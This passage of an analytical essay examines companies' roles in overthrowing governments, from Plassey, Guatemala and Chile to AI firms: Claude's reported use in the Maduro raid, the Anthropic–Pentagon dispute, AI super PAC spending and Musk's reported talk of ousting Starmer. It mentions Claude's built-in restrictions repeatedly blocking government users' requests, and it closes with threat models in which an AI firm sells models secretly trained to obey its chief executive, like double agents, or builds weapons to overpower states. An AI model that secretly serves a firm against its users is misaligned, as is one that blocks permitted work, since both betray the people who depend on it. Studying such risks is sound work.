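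Other research has reached different results. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, cites work by Alexander Downes and two colleagues, who found that American trade with Latin American countries fell by 37.5 per cent after the United States replaced their governments. Her own analysis of Cold War operations found no clear effect on total trade. The three findings conflict less than they seem to, because Berger and colleagues found an increase only in imports from the United States, while the other two studies measured trade in both directions. The Latin American study also goes back to 1816, more than a century before the CIA was founded.

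The companies that gained in the trade study were exporters, while those usually accused of wanting coups, such as United Fruit and ITT, had invested abroad. American direct investment did not increase under CIA influence. Berger and colleagues think the exporters had probably lobbied Washington, but have no direct evidence. They accept the historians' view that the CIA acted mainly out of fear of communism.

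### Security or property?

O'Rourke found little support for the company explanation in her list of 64 covert American attempts to change governments between 1947 and 1989. Most of the targets in Eastern Europe, Africa and Asia had no significant American business to protect, and the same was true of some in the Western Hemisphere, such as Grenada and Haiti. Washington also left alone some governments that took American property, including Peru's military regime in the 1960s.

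She gives more weight to a broader economic motive, the United States' wish to lead a capitalist world economy, which she calls important but secondary. In her account, the United States intervened mainly for security. It wanted to weaken the Soviet bloc, stop other countries from joining it, or keep control of its own region. Guatemala and Chile belong to the regional group, while the intervention in Iran was meant to keep it out of the Soviet bloc.

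Her argument works well against the claim that companies drove American covert action in general. It is less useful for judging the few countries where a company had a great deal at stake. Thirteen of her 64 cases are operations that began in 1949 against the Soviet Union, individual Soviet republics and communist states in Europe, and counting each separately makes company interests look rarer. In the share-price study's list of CIA operations, by contrast, six of the eight that involved planning a coup were against governments that had expropriated multinational companies. But Washington also tended to suspect such governments of communism, so the list doesn't settle whether company interests drove the operations.

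O'Rourke's evidence on individual companies is mixed. Richard Bissell, who helped plan the Guatemalan operation for the CIA, denied that rescuing United Fruit played any significant role in the decision. But he admitted that the company had "quite a lot to do with" drawing Washington's attention to Guatemala as a communist threat. Days after the Chilean coup, Kissinger told Nixon privately that "whenever the ITT came to us, we turned them off". Kissinger's claim fits the White House's record but not the CIA's, because CIA officers had advised ITT on how to get money to Allende's rival.

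More broadly, O'Rourke acknowledges that she has no comparison group of governments that Washington could have tried to overthrow but didn't. She relies instead on declassified records of what officials said to one another. Those records are valuable, but officials persuaded by a company's complaint may still have written it up as a security problem. In a scholars' roundtable published by ISSF, one reviewer also pointed out that leaders want to avoid blame for covert action because of domestic politics, which her theory leaves out. Company lobbying is part of domestic politics, so the theory could miss it too.

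Economic motives look stronger when one starts with expropriations. Maurer's *The Empire Trap*, a history of how the United States protected American property abroad from 1893 onwards, describes investors drawing their government into disputes it might have preferred to avoid. According to the book's publisher, sanctions or covert action won owners at least the market value of their property in almost every case, despite growing strategic risks. International arbitration finally gave presidents a respectable excuse to stay out, and their need for one suggests that investors' pressure was real. Gulati's review of the book, *Empire Lite*, compares the policy to a bailout, because taxpayers paid to rescue investors who had knowingly taken risks abroad.

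Maurer and O'Rourke disagree less than they seem to, because they study different outcomes. An expropriated company could usually expect its government to help it get compensation. It had much less reason to expect a coup, and Washington could press a government for compensation without trying to replace it.

### From profit to cause

After the 1953 coup in Iran, five American oil companies received 40 per cent of the royalties from an industry that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had previously monopolised. Their gains do not prove that they were responsible for the coup, which Washington may have supported for other reasons. According to a historian O'Rourke quotes, American officials had been willing to accept Iran's nationalisation as long as the two sides negotiated a settlement.

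A company usually gains when a ruler who seized its property falls from power, no matter who arranged it. The seizure could also convince officials that the ruler was a communist. Removals and company profits would then be correlated even if the companies had never contacted the CIA.

The share-price study does show that companies had good reason to lobby. By its figures, the property ITT eventually lost in Chile was worth $107 million, about a hundred times what the company had offered the American government to keep Allende out. But officials turned down that offer, and they also turned down Anaconda's request for help in the 1970 election, even though Anaconda stood to lose two thirds of its market value, compared with ITT's 4 per cent.

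Share prices in the study showed no trend in the 20 days before an approval, so the CIA does not seem to have acted because a company's shares were falling. The lack of a rise is also weak evidence that company insiders did not know an approval was coming, since some of them might have bought shares early and pushed the price up. But executives who had lobbied for a coup could have known about the approval and chosen not to trade on it.

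Records showing that officials changed course after a company approached them would be much stronger evidence. Iran is a possible example. Kermit Roosevelt, a CIA officer who met with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later alleged that it had proposed the original plan for the coup. If so, the company helped plan the removal, but its proposal may not explain why Washington agreed. Truman's administration had tried to broker a deal between Britain and Iran, while Eisenhower approved a coup in July 1953, six months after taking office. The company's loss was the same under both presidents, so it cannot explain the change by itself.

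Researchers could also compare governments that had expropriated a large American company with governments that hadn't but that Washington considered equally close to communism. If covert action was more common against the first group, property probably mattered apart from concerns about communism. Cases where a company's interests clashed with its government's would be even more useful. In Honduras in 1911, for example, Zemurray wanted to overthrow the president whose loan treaty Taft was trying to secure.

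## What did governments do to the companies afterwards?

A company that profits from a ruler's fall could lose that money if its own government punished it. The British and American governments did eventually act against the companies involved in Bengal, Guatemala and Chile, but never for removing a ruler. Parliament took over the East India Company's powers in stages, often when the Company needed money. The American government sued United Fruit over the way it sold bananas and charged ITT executives with lying about Chile.

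### Parliament and Clive

The British government first responded to the Company's conquests by asking for a share of the proceeds, and from 1767 the Company paid it £400,000 a year. Then a famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population, and reports of the Company's conduct there caused outrage in Britain. In April 1772 Colonel John Burgoyne, an MP, persuaded the House of Commons to set up a committee to investigate misconduct, and this committee later questioned Clive about Plassey. The Company did not ask the government for a loan until a few months afterwards, when it ran short of cash.

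On 10 May 1773 Burgoyne proposed three general resolutions, all of which the House passed. They stated that anything British subjects gained by military force, or by treaty with foreign princes, belonged to the state; that keeping it for themselves was illegal; and that Company servants had taken large sums in this way. A week later Burgoyne named Clive, listed the £234,000 he had received after Plassey, and asked MPs to declare that he had abused his powers. Burgoyne also attacked the coup itself, arguing that the nawab had committed no open act of hostility when Clive's committee turned against him, and that every later change of ruler in Bengal had followed the same model.

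Burgoyne wanted the money to go towards the Company's debts and to people who had suffered losses. He did not propose returning it to the nawab's treasury, which had paid it.

Clive replied that Company men had accepted presents for 150 years, and read out letters in which the directors approved of what he had done. Under Burgoyne's resolutions, these gains belonged to "the state". Clive argued that if this meant the Company, then the Company had already allowed him to keep them. He also accused ministers and directors of blaming him for financial troubles at the Company that they had helped to cause. He was partly right, since the directors had praised the coup for as long as it seemed profitable.

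Clive's supporters then removed the motion's claims that he had abused his powers and had obtained the money through them. The amended motion, which recorded only that he had received £234,000, passed by 155 votes to 95. The House rejected a separate motion that he had abused his powers, then declared unanimously that he had rendered "great and meritorious services to his country". Clive kept his fortune and died the following year.

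### How the Company lost its powers

Parliament was much tougher on the Company than on Clive. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* reports that Lord North, the prime minister, said the Crown would govern the Company's territory better than directors who were "incapable of governing it". In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million and limited its dividend to 6 per cent until it repaid the loan. In exchange, the Company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general with a council of four, set up a new court in Calcutta and banned officials from taking presents. Much of the Act was a response to misconduct, and the Company's debts left it in no position to refuse.

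Wars in India soon drained the Company's treasury again, and in 1783 it asked for more relief. Its shares fell from £284 in 1769 to £122 in 1784. Debt and misconduct both led to that year's India Act, which put six government appointees, the Board of Control, in charge of monitoring and directing Company policy. The government also gained the final say over the Company's nominations of officials in India, according to UK Parliament. The Act also set up a court in Britain to try people for offences committed in India.

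The impeachment of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, had the least to do with debt. The House of Commons accused him of extortion, corruption and mistreating Indian rulers, including the raja of Benares, whom he had driven out in 1781. None of the charges concerned Plassey, where he had held no command. The House of Lords tried him from February 1788 to April 1795 and acquitted him on every charge. The trial left him with enormous legal bills, and the Company gave him a pension.

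Government supervision did not make the Company solvent. In a debate of about 1812, an MP named Creevey complained that the Company had been a "constant burden and grievance to the nation" since 1765, according to IANS's *A Company in crisis*. Under a 1793 agreement it was supposed to pay the public £500,000 a year, but it had done so once in 19 years, and the public had lent it £1.5 million instead. Its debt in India, which should have fallen from £8 million to £2 million, had grown to £30 million.

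Parliament ended most of the Company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, largely because other British merchants wanted the business. The Company went on governing India until 1857, when many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. The Crown took over its territories and army the next year, mainly because the Company had lost control of the army and the British government no longer trusted it to rule. Its debts and its officers' conduct in Clive's time mattered less. Shareholders still did well, because Parliament had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian revenues, which they received until 1874.

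### The suit against United Fruit

The US Justice Department sued United Fruit on 2 July 1954, five days after Árbenz resigned, but the case predated the coup. The State Department had it put on hold in 1951. In 1953 the National Security Council asked the Justice Department to wait again, and the council returned to the question on 17 June 1954, according to College of Wooster's *Document 7*. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that announcing the suit within days would help Árbenz's side of the argument.

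According to an official paper excerpted by College of Wooster, the Justice Department believed that United Fruit was fixing prices, dividing up markets, and reserving shipping space it did not need so that competitors could not use it. The paper argued that a suit against the company would harm national security "regardless of the merits", because it would strengthen the Guatemalan government. That objection no longer applied after Árbenz fell.

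The suit also had some diplomatic value. Time wrote that July that it might destroy the "legend" that American policy in Central America existed to raise United Fruit's dividends. The suit shows that Washington was willing to act against the company. But officials had protected the company from the law for three years because of Guatemala, so the suit hardly proves that they kept legal action against it separate from their policy toward Guatemala.

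United Fruit settled in February 1958, just before the trial, without admitting anything. It agreed to create a competitor able to import about nine million stems of bananas a year, roughly 35 per cent of United Fruit's own 1957 imports, according to Time's *Banana Split*. It had until mid-1966 to submit a plan and another four years to carry it out. It also had to sell its shares in the railway that Guatemalans had accused of overcharging them. United Fruit's president was pleased that the settlement barely touched its foreign operations, and the company's share price rose by more than 8 per cent after the announcement.

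In December 1972, 18 years after the coup, United Fruit sold its plantations at Bananera, one of its two big Guatemalan estates, to Del Monte, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Modified Final Judgment*. Del Monte was another American fruit company, so the land did not go to Guatemalans. In 1978 the court agreed to let the remaining restrictions lapse ten years after the sale. They covered contracts, prices, shipping and competitors, and did not prohibit United Fruit from lobbying for another coup.

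### ITT before the Senate

ITT's scheming began to hurt the company before Allende fell. It had deducted $70 million from its 1971 profits to cover the losses it expected in Chile beyond what insurance would cover, according to Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles*. After its papers became public and Allende moved to nationalise the telephone company, ITT had little hope of recovering that money.

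The Senate subcommittee held its hearings in March and April 1973. It wanted to examine the election and the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a government agency that insured American companies against expropriation abroad. Jack Blum, one of the investigators, says in Tax Justice Network's *The Corruption Diaries* that the senators wondered whether such insurance gave Washington a reason to intervene, since taxpayers would have to cover the companies' losses.

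Harold Geneen, ITT's chairman and the last of 29 witnesses, testified that the company had taken no steps to block Allende's election, but it had given $350,000 to Allende's opponents. Geneen may have meant only the Chilean Congress's formal election of Allende in October 1970, since nobody accepted ITT's offer of money to influence that vote. Even so, his testimony would have given a senator a false impression.

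The subcommittee could embarrass ITT but not punish it. After the coup, Blum tried to interest several senators in investigating further but found them cautious. When he apologised to Chilean embassy staff for not exposing more, they said Chile should have held the hearings itself.

### The insurance claim

OPIC came closest to penalizing ITT financially. ITT valued its share of the telephone company at $153 million, while Allende's government had offered just over $13 million, according to EBSCO. ITT claimed about $95 million from OPIC, which refused in 1973 amid accusations that the company had plotted against Allende. ITT took the dispute to arbitration, and in November 1974 the arbitrators decided that OPIC should pay, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chile Formally Takes ITT Stake in Phone Firm* (1974).

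The notes to the decision, *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation, Sud America v. Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1974), suggest that Washington's own behaviour weakened OPIC's case. The arbitrators found no sign that the CIA had ever told ITT its approaches were improper, and noted that the agency had kept in touch with the company. The evidence before them did not show what the American government had done as a result of ITT's efforts. They added that the policy ITT had urged was partly consistent with a 1961 law in which Congress described communist expansion as a danger to American security.

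The arbitrators also had an incomplete record, because the Senate staff did not publish the details of ITT's payments until a year later. In 1978 prosecutors alleged that two ITT executives had also made false statements to the arbitrators, according to *2 ITT Aides Charged in Chile Probe*. The allegation never reached a verdict.

Chile paid most of ITT's compensation for its telephone company, which Allende's government had taken over without buying. The military government formally expropriated the company in December 1974 so that it could compensate ITT, and then agreed to pay $135.2 million, according to The Washington Post's *ITT Settles Chile Claims with OPIC*. That was about ten times what Allende's government had offered, and 88 per cent of ITT's own valuation. OPIC, the US government's overseas investment insurer, bought some of the notes Chile had issued to ITT, guaranteed others,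 and returned $4 million in premiums. ITT was much better off after the coup, though the settlement does not show that the company had a hand in it.

### The perjury cases

Prosecutors in Washington concentrated on whether people had lied to the Senate. That was easier to prove than a crime committed in Chile, and in 1970 no American law specifically banned a company from paying a foreign candidate.

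Harold Hendrix, ITT's former public relations director for Latin America, pleaded guilty in November 1976 to failing to testify fully, and agreed to help the prosecutors. The next to be prosecuted was Richard Helms, who had received Nixon's order to stop Allende as the CIA's director in 1970. In 1973 he twice misled senators about the agency's efforts. The Justice Department could have charged him with two counts of perjury, each carrying up to five years in prison, but let him plead no contest to two misdemeanours instead. In November 1977 a judge told him that he stood before the court "in disgrace and shame", then fined him $2,000 and suspended a two-year sentence, according to Time's *Helms Makes a Deal*. Former CIA colleagues raised the money for the fine at a dinner, The Harvard Crimson reported.

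On 20 March 1978, hours before the five-year time limit expired, the department charged Edward Gerrity, an ITT senior vice-president, and Robert Berrellez, who had represented the company in Santiago. *Two I.T.T. Officials Are Accused by U.S. of Perjury on Chile* (New York Times, 1978) reported that Geneen would probably not be charged. A column from the previous September, *Edward Korry and the Unsplit Chilean Beans* (1977), had claimed that a grand jury wanted to indict him. Blum thought Geneen should have been prosecuted, but also that Geneen had chosen his words more carefully than his subordinates had.

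The government dropped both cases to avoid revealing secrets in court. In August 1978 the department dropped three of the six charges against Gerrity to protect American intelligence, according to The Washington Star's *3 Charges Dropped Against ITT Executive* (1978). Berrellez's lawyer said he could prove that CIA officers, on orders from above, had induced Berrellez to lie. At a closed hearing that October, prosecutors tried to limit what the defence could raise, according to Kaplan and Rothenberg's *The Berrellez Case* (1979). *ITT Jury Dismissed, Deadline Set* explains that a Senate report called this kind of defence "graymail" because it forces the government to choose between revealing secrets and giving up the prosecution. The government dropped its case against Berrellez in February 1979. It also dropped the remaining charges against Gerrity, again saying that it did not want to reveal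 secrets in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *R. Berrellez; ITT Inquiry Figure*.

Edward Korry, the former ambassador to Chile, believed that officials were covering up a network of relationships between companies and several administrations. He had a grievance, since Nixon and the CIA had hidden Track II from him, but the cases support a weaker version of his theory. The more closely ITT had worked with the CIA, the more secrets its executives could threaten to reveal, and the harder they were to convict. The original indictment named Hernán Cubillos, who by then was Chile's foreign minister, but prosecutors removed his name from the revised version.

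### Do governments bring such companies under control?

| | East India Company | United Fruit | ITT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government acted on | Debts, corruption and later a rebellion | Monopoly in the banana trade | False testimony about the 1970 election |
| Delay | 16 years from Plassey to the Regulating Act; 101 to the end of Company rule | 5 days from Árbenz's fall to the suit; 18 years to the sale of Bananera | 6 to 7 years from the payments to the first convictions |
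| Who paid a penalty | The Company lost its powers; Clive kept his money | The company sold assets; no individual punished | Hendrix and Helms; no penalty for the company from these cases |
| What the ruler's country gained | No repayment | No land from the sale of Bananera, which went to another American company | No repayment; Chile compensated ITT |

The East India Company, whose history William Dalrymple uses as a model for technology firms, is the best evidence that home governments eventually get such companies under control. Parliament succeeded because the Company depended on it for loans and, from 1793, for the renewal of its charter every twenty years. Each renewal gave MPs a chance to change the terms. United Fruit and ITT did not depend on Washington in that way.

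But government control of the Company did not protect Indian rulers from it. The India Act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes and honour. Over the next seventy years, the Company conquered or annexed much of the subcontinent under the supervision of the government's Board of Control. In 1856 it deposed the king of Awadh, its ally, and took his kingdom.

Governments acted too late to reverse most of the damage. When Parliament passed the Regulating Act, the nawabs of Bengal had already lost their army and their revenue, and Bengal stayed under British rule until 1947. In Guatemala, Castillo Armas had undone the land reform well before United Fruit settled its antitrust case, and a civil war that began in 1960 lasted 36 years. Chile's generals were still in power when the last perjury case collapsed, and they stayed until 1990.

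American law did change after the ITT affair. In 1974, partly because of revelations about Chile, Congress required the president to approve each CIA covert operation and report it to congressional committees. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned American companies from paying foreign officials, parties or candidates to win or keep business. The act followed bribery scandals at hundreds of companies, so ITT was only a small part of the reason for it. A payment like the one to Alessandri's campaign would now be legally risky, but a company could still lawfully ask its own government to act against a foreign leader, as Geneen did with Allende.

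Leander Starr Jameson received the quickest and harshest punishment of anyone in these cases. He was sentenced to prison about seven months after his raid on the Transvaal. The raid had failed, embarrassed his government and gained it nothing. When he had earlier invaded Lobengula's kingdom and won, London let the company keep the territory.

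## What part have AI firms played in choosing or removing leaders so far?

No AI firm is known to have overthrown a government. The closest case is the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, when the military reportedly used a model bought from an AI firm. Selling a government a tool is different from backing what the government does with it. People linked to AI companies have also spent heavily on American elections, and Elon Musk, founder of the AI firm xAI, reportedly discussed how to remove Britain's prime minister.

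### Claude and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and took him to New York. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela each said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, two people who knew about the operation said the military used Claude, a model made by the American firm Anthropic, during the raid as well as in preparing for it.

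Nobody has disclosed what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and may have used it similarly that night, but this is a guess. Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts, builds Claude into its security products through a partnership with Anthropic. The military may have had access to Claude that way, though Axios could not confirm it. Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in the raid.

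If the reports are right, I still don't think Anthropic supplied force. It had sold Claude for military and intelligence work in general, and there is no sign that it knew about this operation beforehand. A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked afterwards whether the military had used its software to capture Maduro. Anthropic denied asking, but even the official's version suggests that the company had not helped to plan the raid, since it would then have had no need to ask. Similarly, Republic Aviation built the F-47 fighters that the CIA helped Nicaragua to get in 1954, but nobody lists it among the companies that removed Árbenz.

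Oil companies had a more obvious motive. Venezuela took over projects belonging to ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips in 2007, and both companies later won arbitration awards against it. After the raid, President Trump told reporters that he had spoken to oil companies before and after it, but then said he had not told them it was coming. Neither remark shows that a company asked for the raid. Later evidence might show that the companies persuaded the government, only profited from the raid, or did neither. In the Guatemalan case, the documents about United Fruit's lobbyist took decades to come out.

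Maduro's fall would count as a foreign removal under the Archigos rules because American troops carried it out. By contrast, most of the earlier rulers were overthrown by their own officers or by rebels, whom a company could pay.

### The quarrel over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two sides began to disagree that autumn, before the Maduro raid, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

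Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address. The Pentagon said that the law already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If he remembered this correctly, the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, because commanders would not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

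The raid seems to have worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The official who spoke to Axios thought Anthropic's alleged question meant it might disapprove of how the military had used Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had talked to partners such as Palantir only about routine technical matters. In court, Michael described an Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier about an operation. Judge Rita Lin did not name the operation, though it sounds like the same incident. She found no evidence of what had worried the executive, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Both sides agreed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any penalties, that the company did not object.

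### Threats and penalties

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as secretary of war, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with forcing Anthropic to supply it because the Pentagon needs it.

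Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal label followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

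The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. OpenAI, one of its main rivals, announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place there.

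### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the label under a law dating from 2010 | The label under a 2018 law |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the penalties for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
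| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most of its claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Next step | Lin refused to delay her injunction | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

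Lin relied mainly on the government's own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in a four-page memorandum justifying the label, complained of the company's hostility "through the press". Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials recorded no supply chain concern until after Hegseth announced the label.

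She also found that Anthropic could not do what Michael's memorandum warned about. Once the military has installed a version of Claude, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin thought this implausible, partly because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

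Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, deferred much more to the Pentagon. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Katsas held that weighing such risks was a job for the president and the secretary of war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, had made a similar argument against Lin's decision. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business,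 but that the Pentagon has to be able to rely on a supplier whose product its missions depend on.

The two courts disagree about motive, but each is more convincing on the measures it was judging. Anthropic's refusal is a good enough reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop a military contractor from using Claude in non-military work. A desire to punish Anthropic explains that much better.

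For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the administration cannot enforce Trump's ban at the other agencies that Lin ruled against, or Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The appeal was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

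### Who could coerce whom?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The company could refuse to sell Claude for two purposes, but the Pentagon could still pursue either with another model or without one. The usage policy was only a contract term. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see whether the military was following it.

Refusing to sell might have been a strong threat in February, because Claude was then the only such model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios. That is presumably why the government gave itself six months to replace it. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to let military users work without many of the usual safeguards, and all three were discussing access to classified systems. By contrast, when United Fruit told Árbenz in 1951 that it might halt its operations, no other company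 could ship Guatemala's bananas.

The government had far more ways to hurt Anthropic than the reverse. It could cancel contracts, frighten customers, threaten prosecution and claim a legal power to make the company supply its product. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and it needed a judge to stop the damage from spreading.

Anthropic recovered some bargaining power in April, when it announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials on 17 April, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had started to use the model. At the time, the administration was defending its penalties against the company in court. So a firm with a model that the government badly wants can get officials to listen even while the government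 is punishing it, but it is still far from being able to force the government to do anything.

In this dispute, Anthropic was arguing with its home government about the terms of a sale. It was not trying to remove anyone, so the dispute fits none of the five roles a company can play in a removal.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' money has played a more direct part in elections. Most of it goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z as aiming to block state rules on AI and punish lawmakers who push for them. A rival network, Public First,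 supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). About $21.3 million of this, or 42 per cent, went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in New York. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature. He lost in June.

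The total includes money spent for Bores as well as against him, so it is hard to say how much the industry's spending contributed to his defeat. Bores thought the spending had helped draw attention to AI as an issue. Other lawmakers may still have concluded that writing an AI bill invites a very expensive campaign against them, which could deter them even if the money did not decide this race.

The November results made the warning less frightening. Leading the Future had been cautious about the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October while its network held $34 million in cash. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the PACs backed lost, as did their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina.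 Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

This resembles ITT's support for Alessandri in that people with a business interest paid to influence who held office. But the money went to races for legislative seats in the donors' own country, where spending on this scale is legal, and none of the candidates was a national leader. The public also learned of the spending within months, whereas ITT's payments took five years to come out. Disclosure was incomplete, though. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

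Of the five roles, AI firms' spending on the midterms is closest to paying insiders, since the money was meant to help or hurt politicians. But no national leader was on the ballot, so the spending fits the history of corporate lobbying more than it fits Chile or Guatemala.

### Musk and the British prime minister

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that Musk had talked privately with allies about how Keir Starmer could be removed as Britain's prime minister before the next election. The story, which the Irish Times reprinted as *Musk examines how to oust Starmer as prime minister* (2025), relied on unnamed people briefed on the matter. Musk did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk wants to oust Starmer before the next election* (2025).

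Musk's idea, according to these people, was to build support for another party, especially the right-wing Reform UK, until the pressure forced a change of prime minister. This could work because a British prime minister holds office by leading the largest party in parliament, and can lose that position between elections. Tony Blair and Boris Johnson both won big majorities and then left mid-term when their popularity fell. Archigos would record such a removal as a regular exit.

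The plan, if there was one, was at an early stage. Reform was polling at 22 per cent, against 28 for Starmer's Labour Party. Days before the report, Musk had fallen out with Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, who had been hoping for a large donation, and Musk was looking into how Farage might be replaced too. Musk did attack Starmer publicly on X, the social network he owned, accusing him of complicity, as chief prosecutor, in the sexual abuse of girls by gangs. Starmer strongly rejected the accusation.

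Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by November 2026, but a January 2025 report about private conversations cannot show that Musk helped bring that about.

It is also doubtful that a company was behind this. One person briefed on the matter said Musk believed that "western civilisation itself is threatened", which is a political rather than commercial motive, and the report does not mention xAI playing any part. Clive and Rhodes also had their own purposes, but they used their companies' soldiers. If Musk had made the donation Farage wanted, he would have been paying insiders. Talking to allies about how to replace a prime minister comes closest to helping to plan, but only if somebody acted on the talk.

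## Could an AI firm remove a government?

An AI firm could already do much of what ITT did in 1970, when it paid a politician's rival and asked its own government to act. It is much less clear whether a firm could overthrow a government by itself. Researchers who take this possibility seriously are mostly thinking of future systems, which would be better than any person at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and could run machines that replace soldiers. The historical cases still help test their arguments, which are largely about what plotters used to need from other people and whether AI could provide it.

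### Dependence on one firm

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI models already find so many flaws in important software that developers rely on AI to fix them in time. Cotra expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and drones, until every army depends on AI for its defence.

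That alone would not give any one company much power. The leading firms have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and their models are fairly interchangeable. But if AI takes over AI research itself, progress could become so fast that a few months' lead would mean a huge difference in ability, and no other AI could protect anyone from the leading firm's.

Cotra describes two ways the firm might use this position. It could sell the police and the army models trained to obey its chief executive over the normal chain of command. The government would be relying on something like a workforce of double agents. Or the firm could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

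Guatemala depended heavily on United Fruit's railway and ships, but Árbenz still took much of the company's land. Depending on AI could be more dangerous because, unlike a railway, it could secretly work against its users as well as stop running. Cotra's first scenario therefore depends on whether a firm could hide whose interests its models are built to serve.

The closest precedent for the second scenario is the Maxim gun, which was decisive against the Ndebele but not against Boers with good rifles. A firm's secret weapons would likewise matter most if no state or rival had anything comparable.

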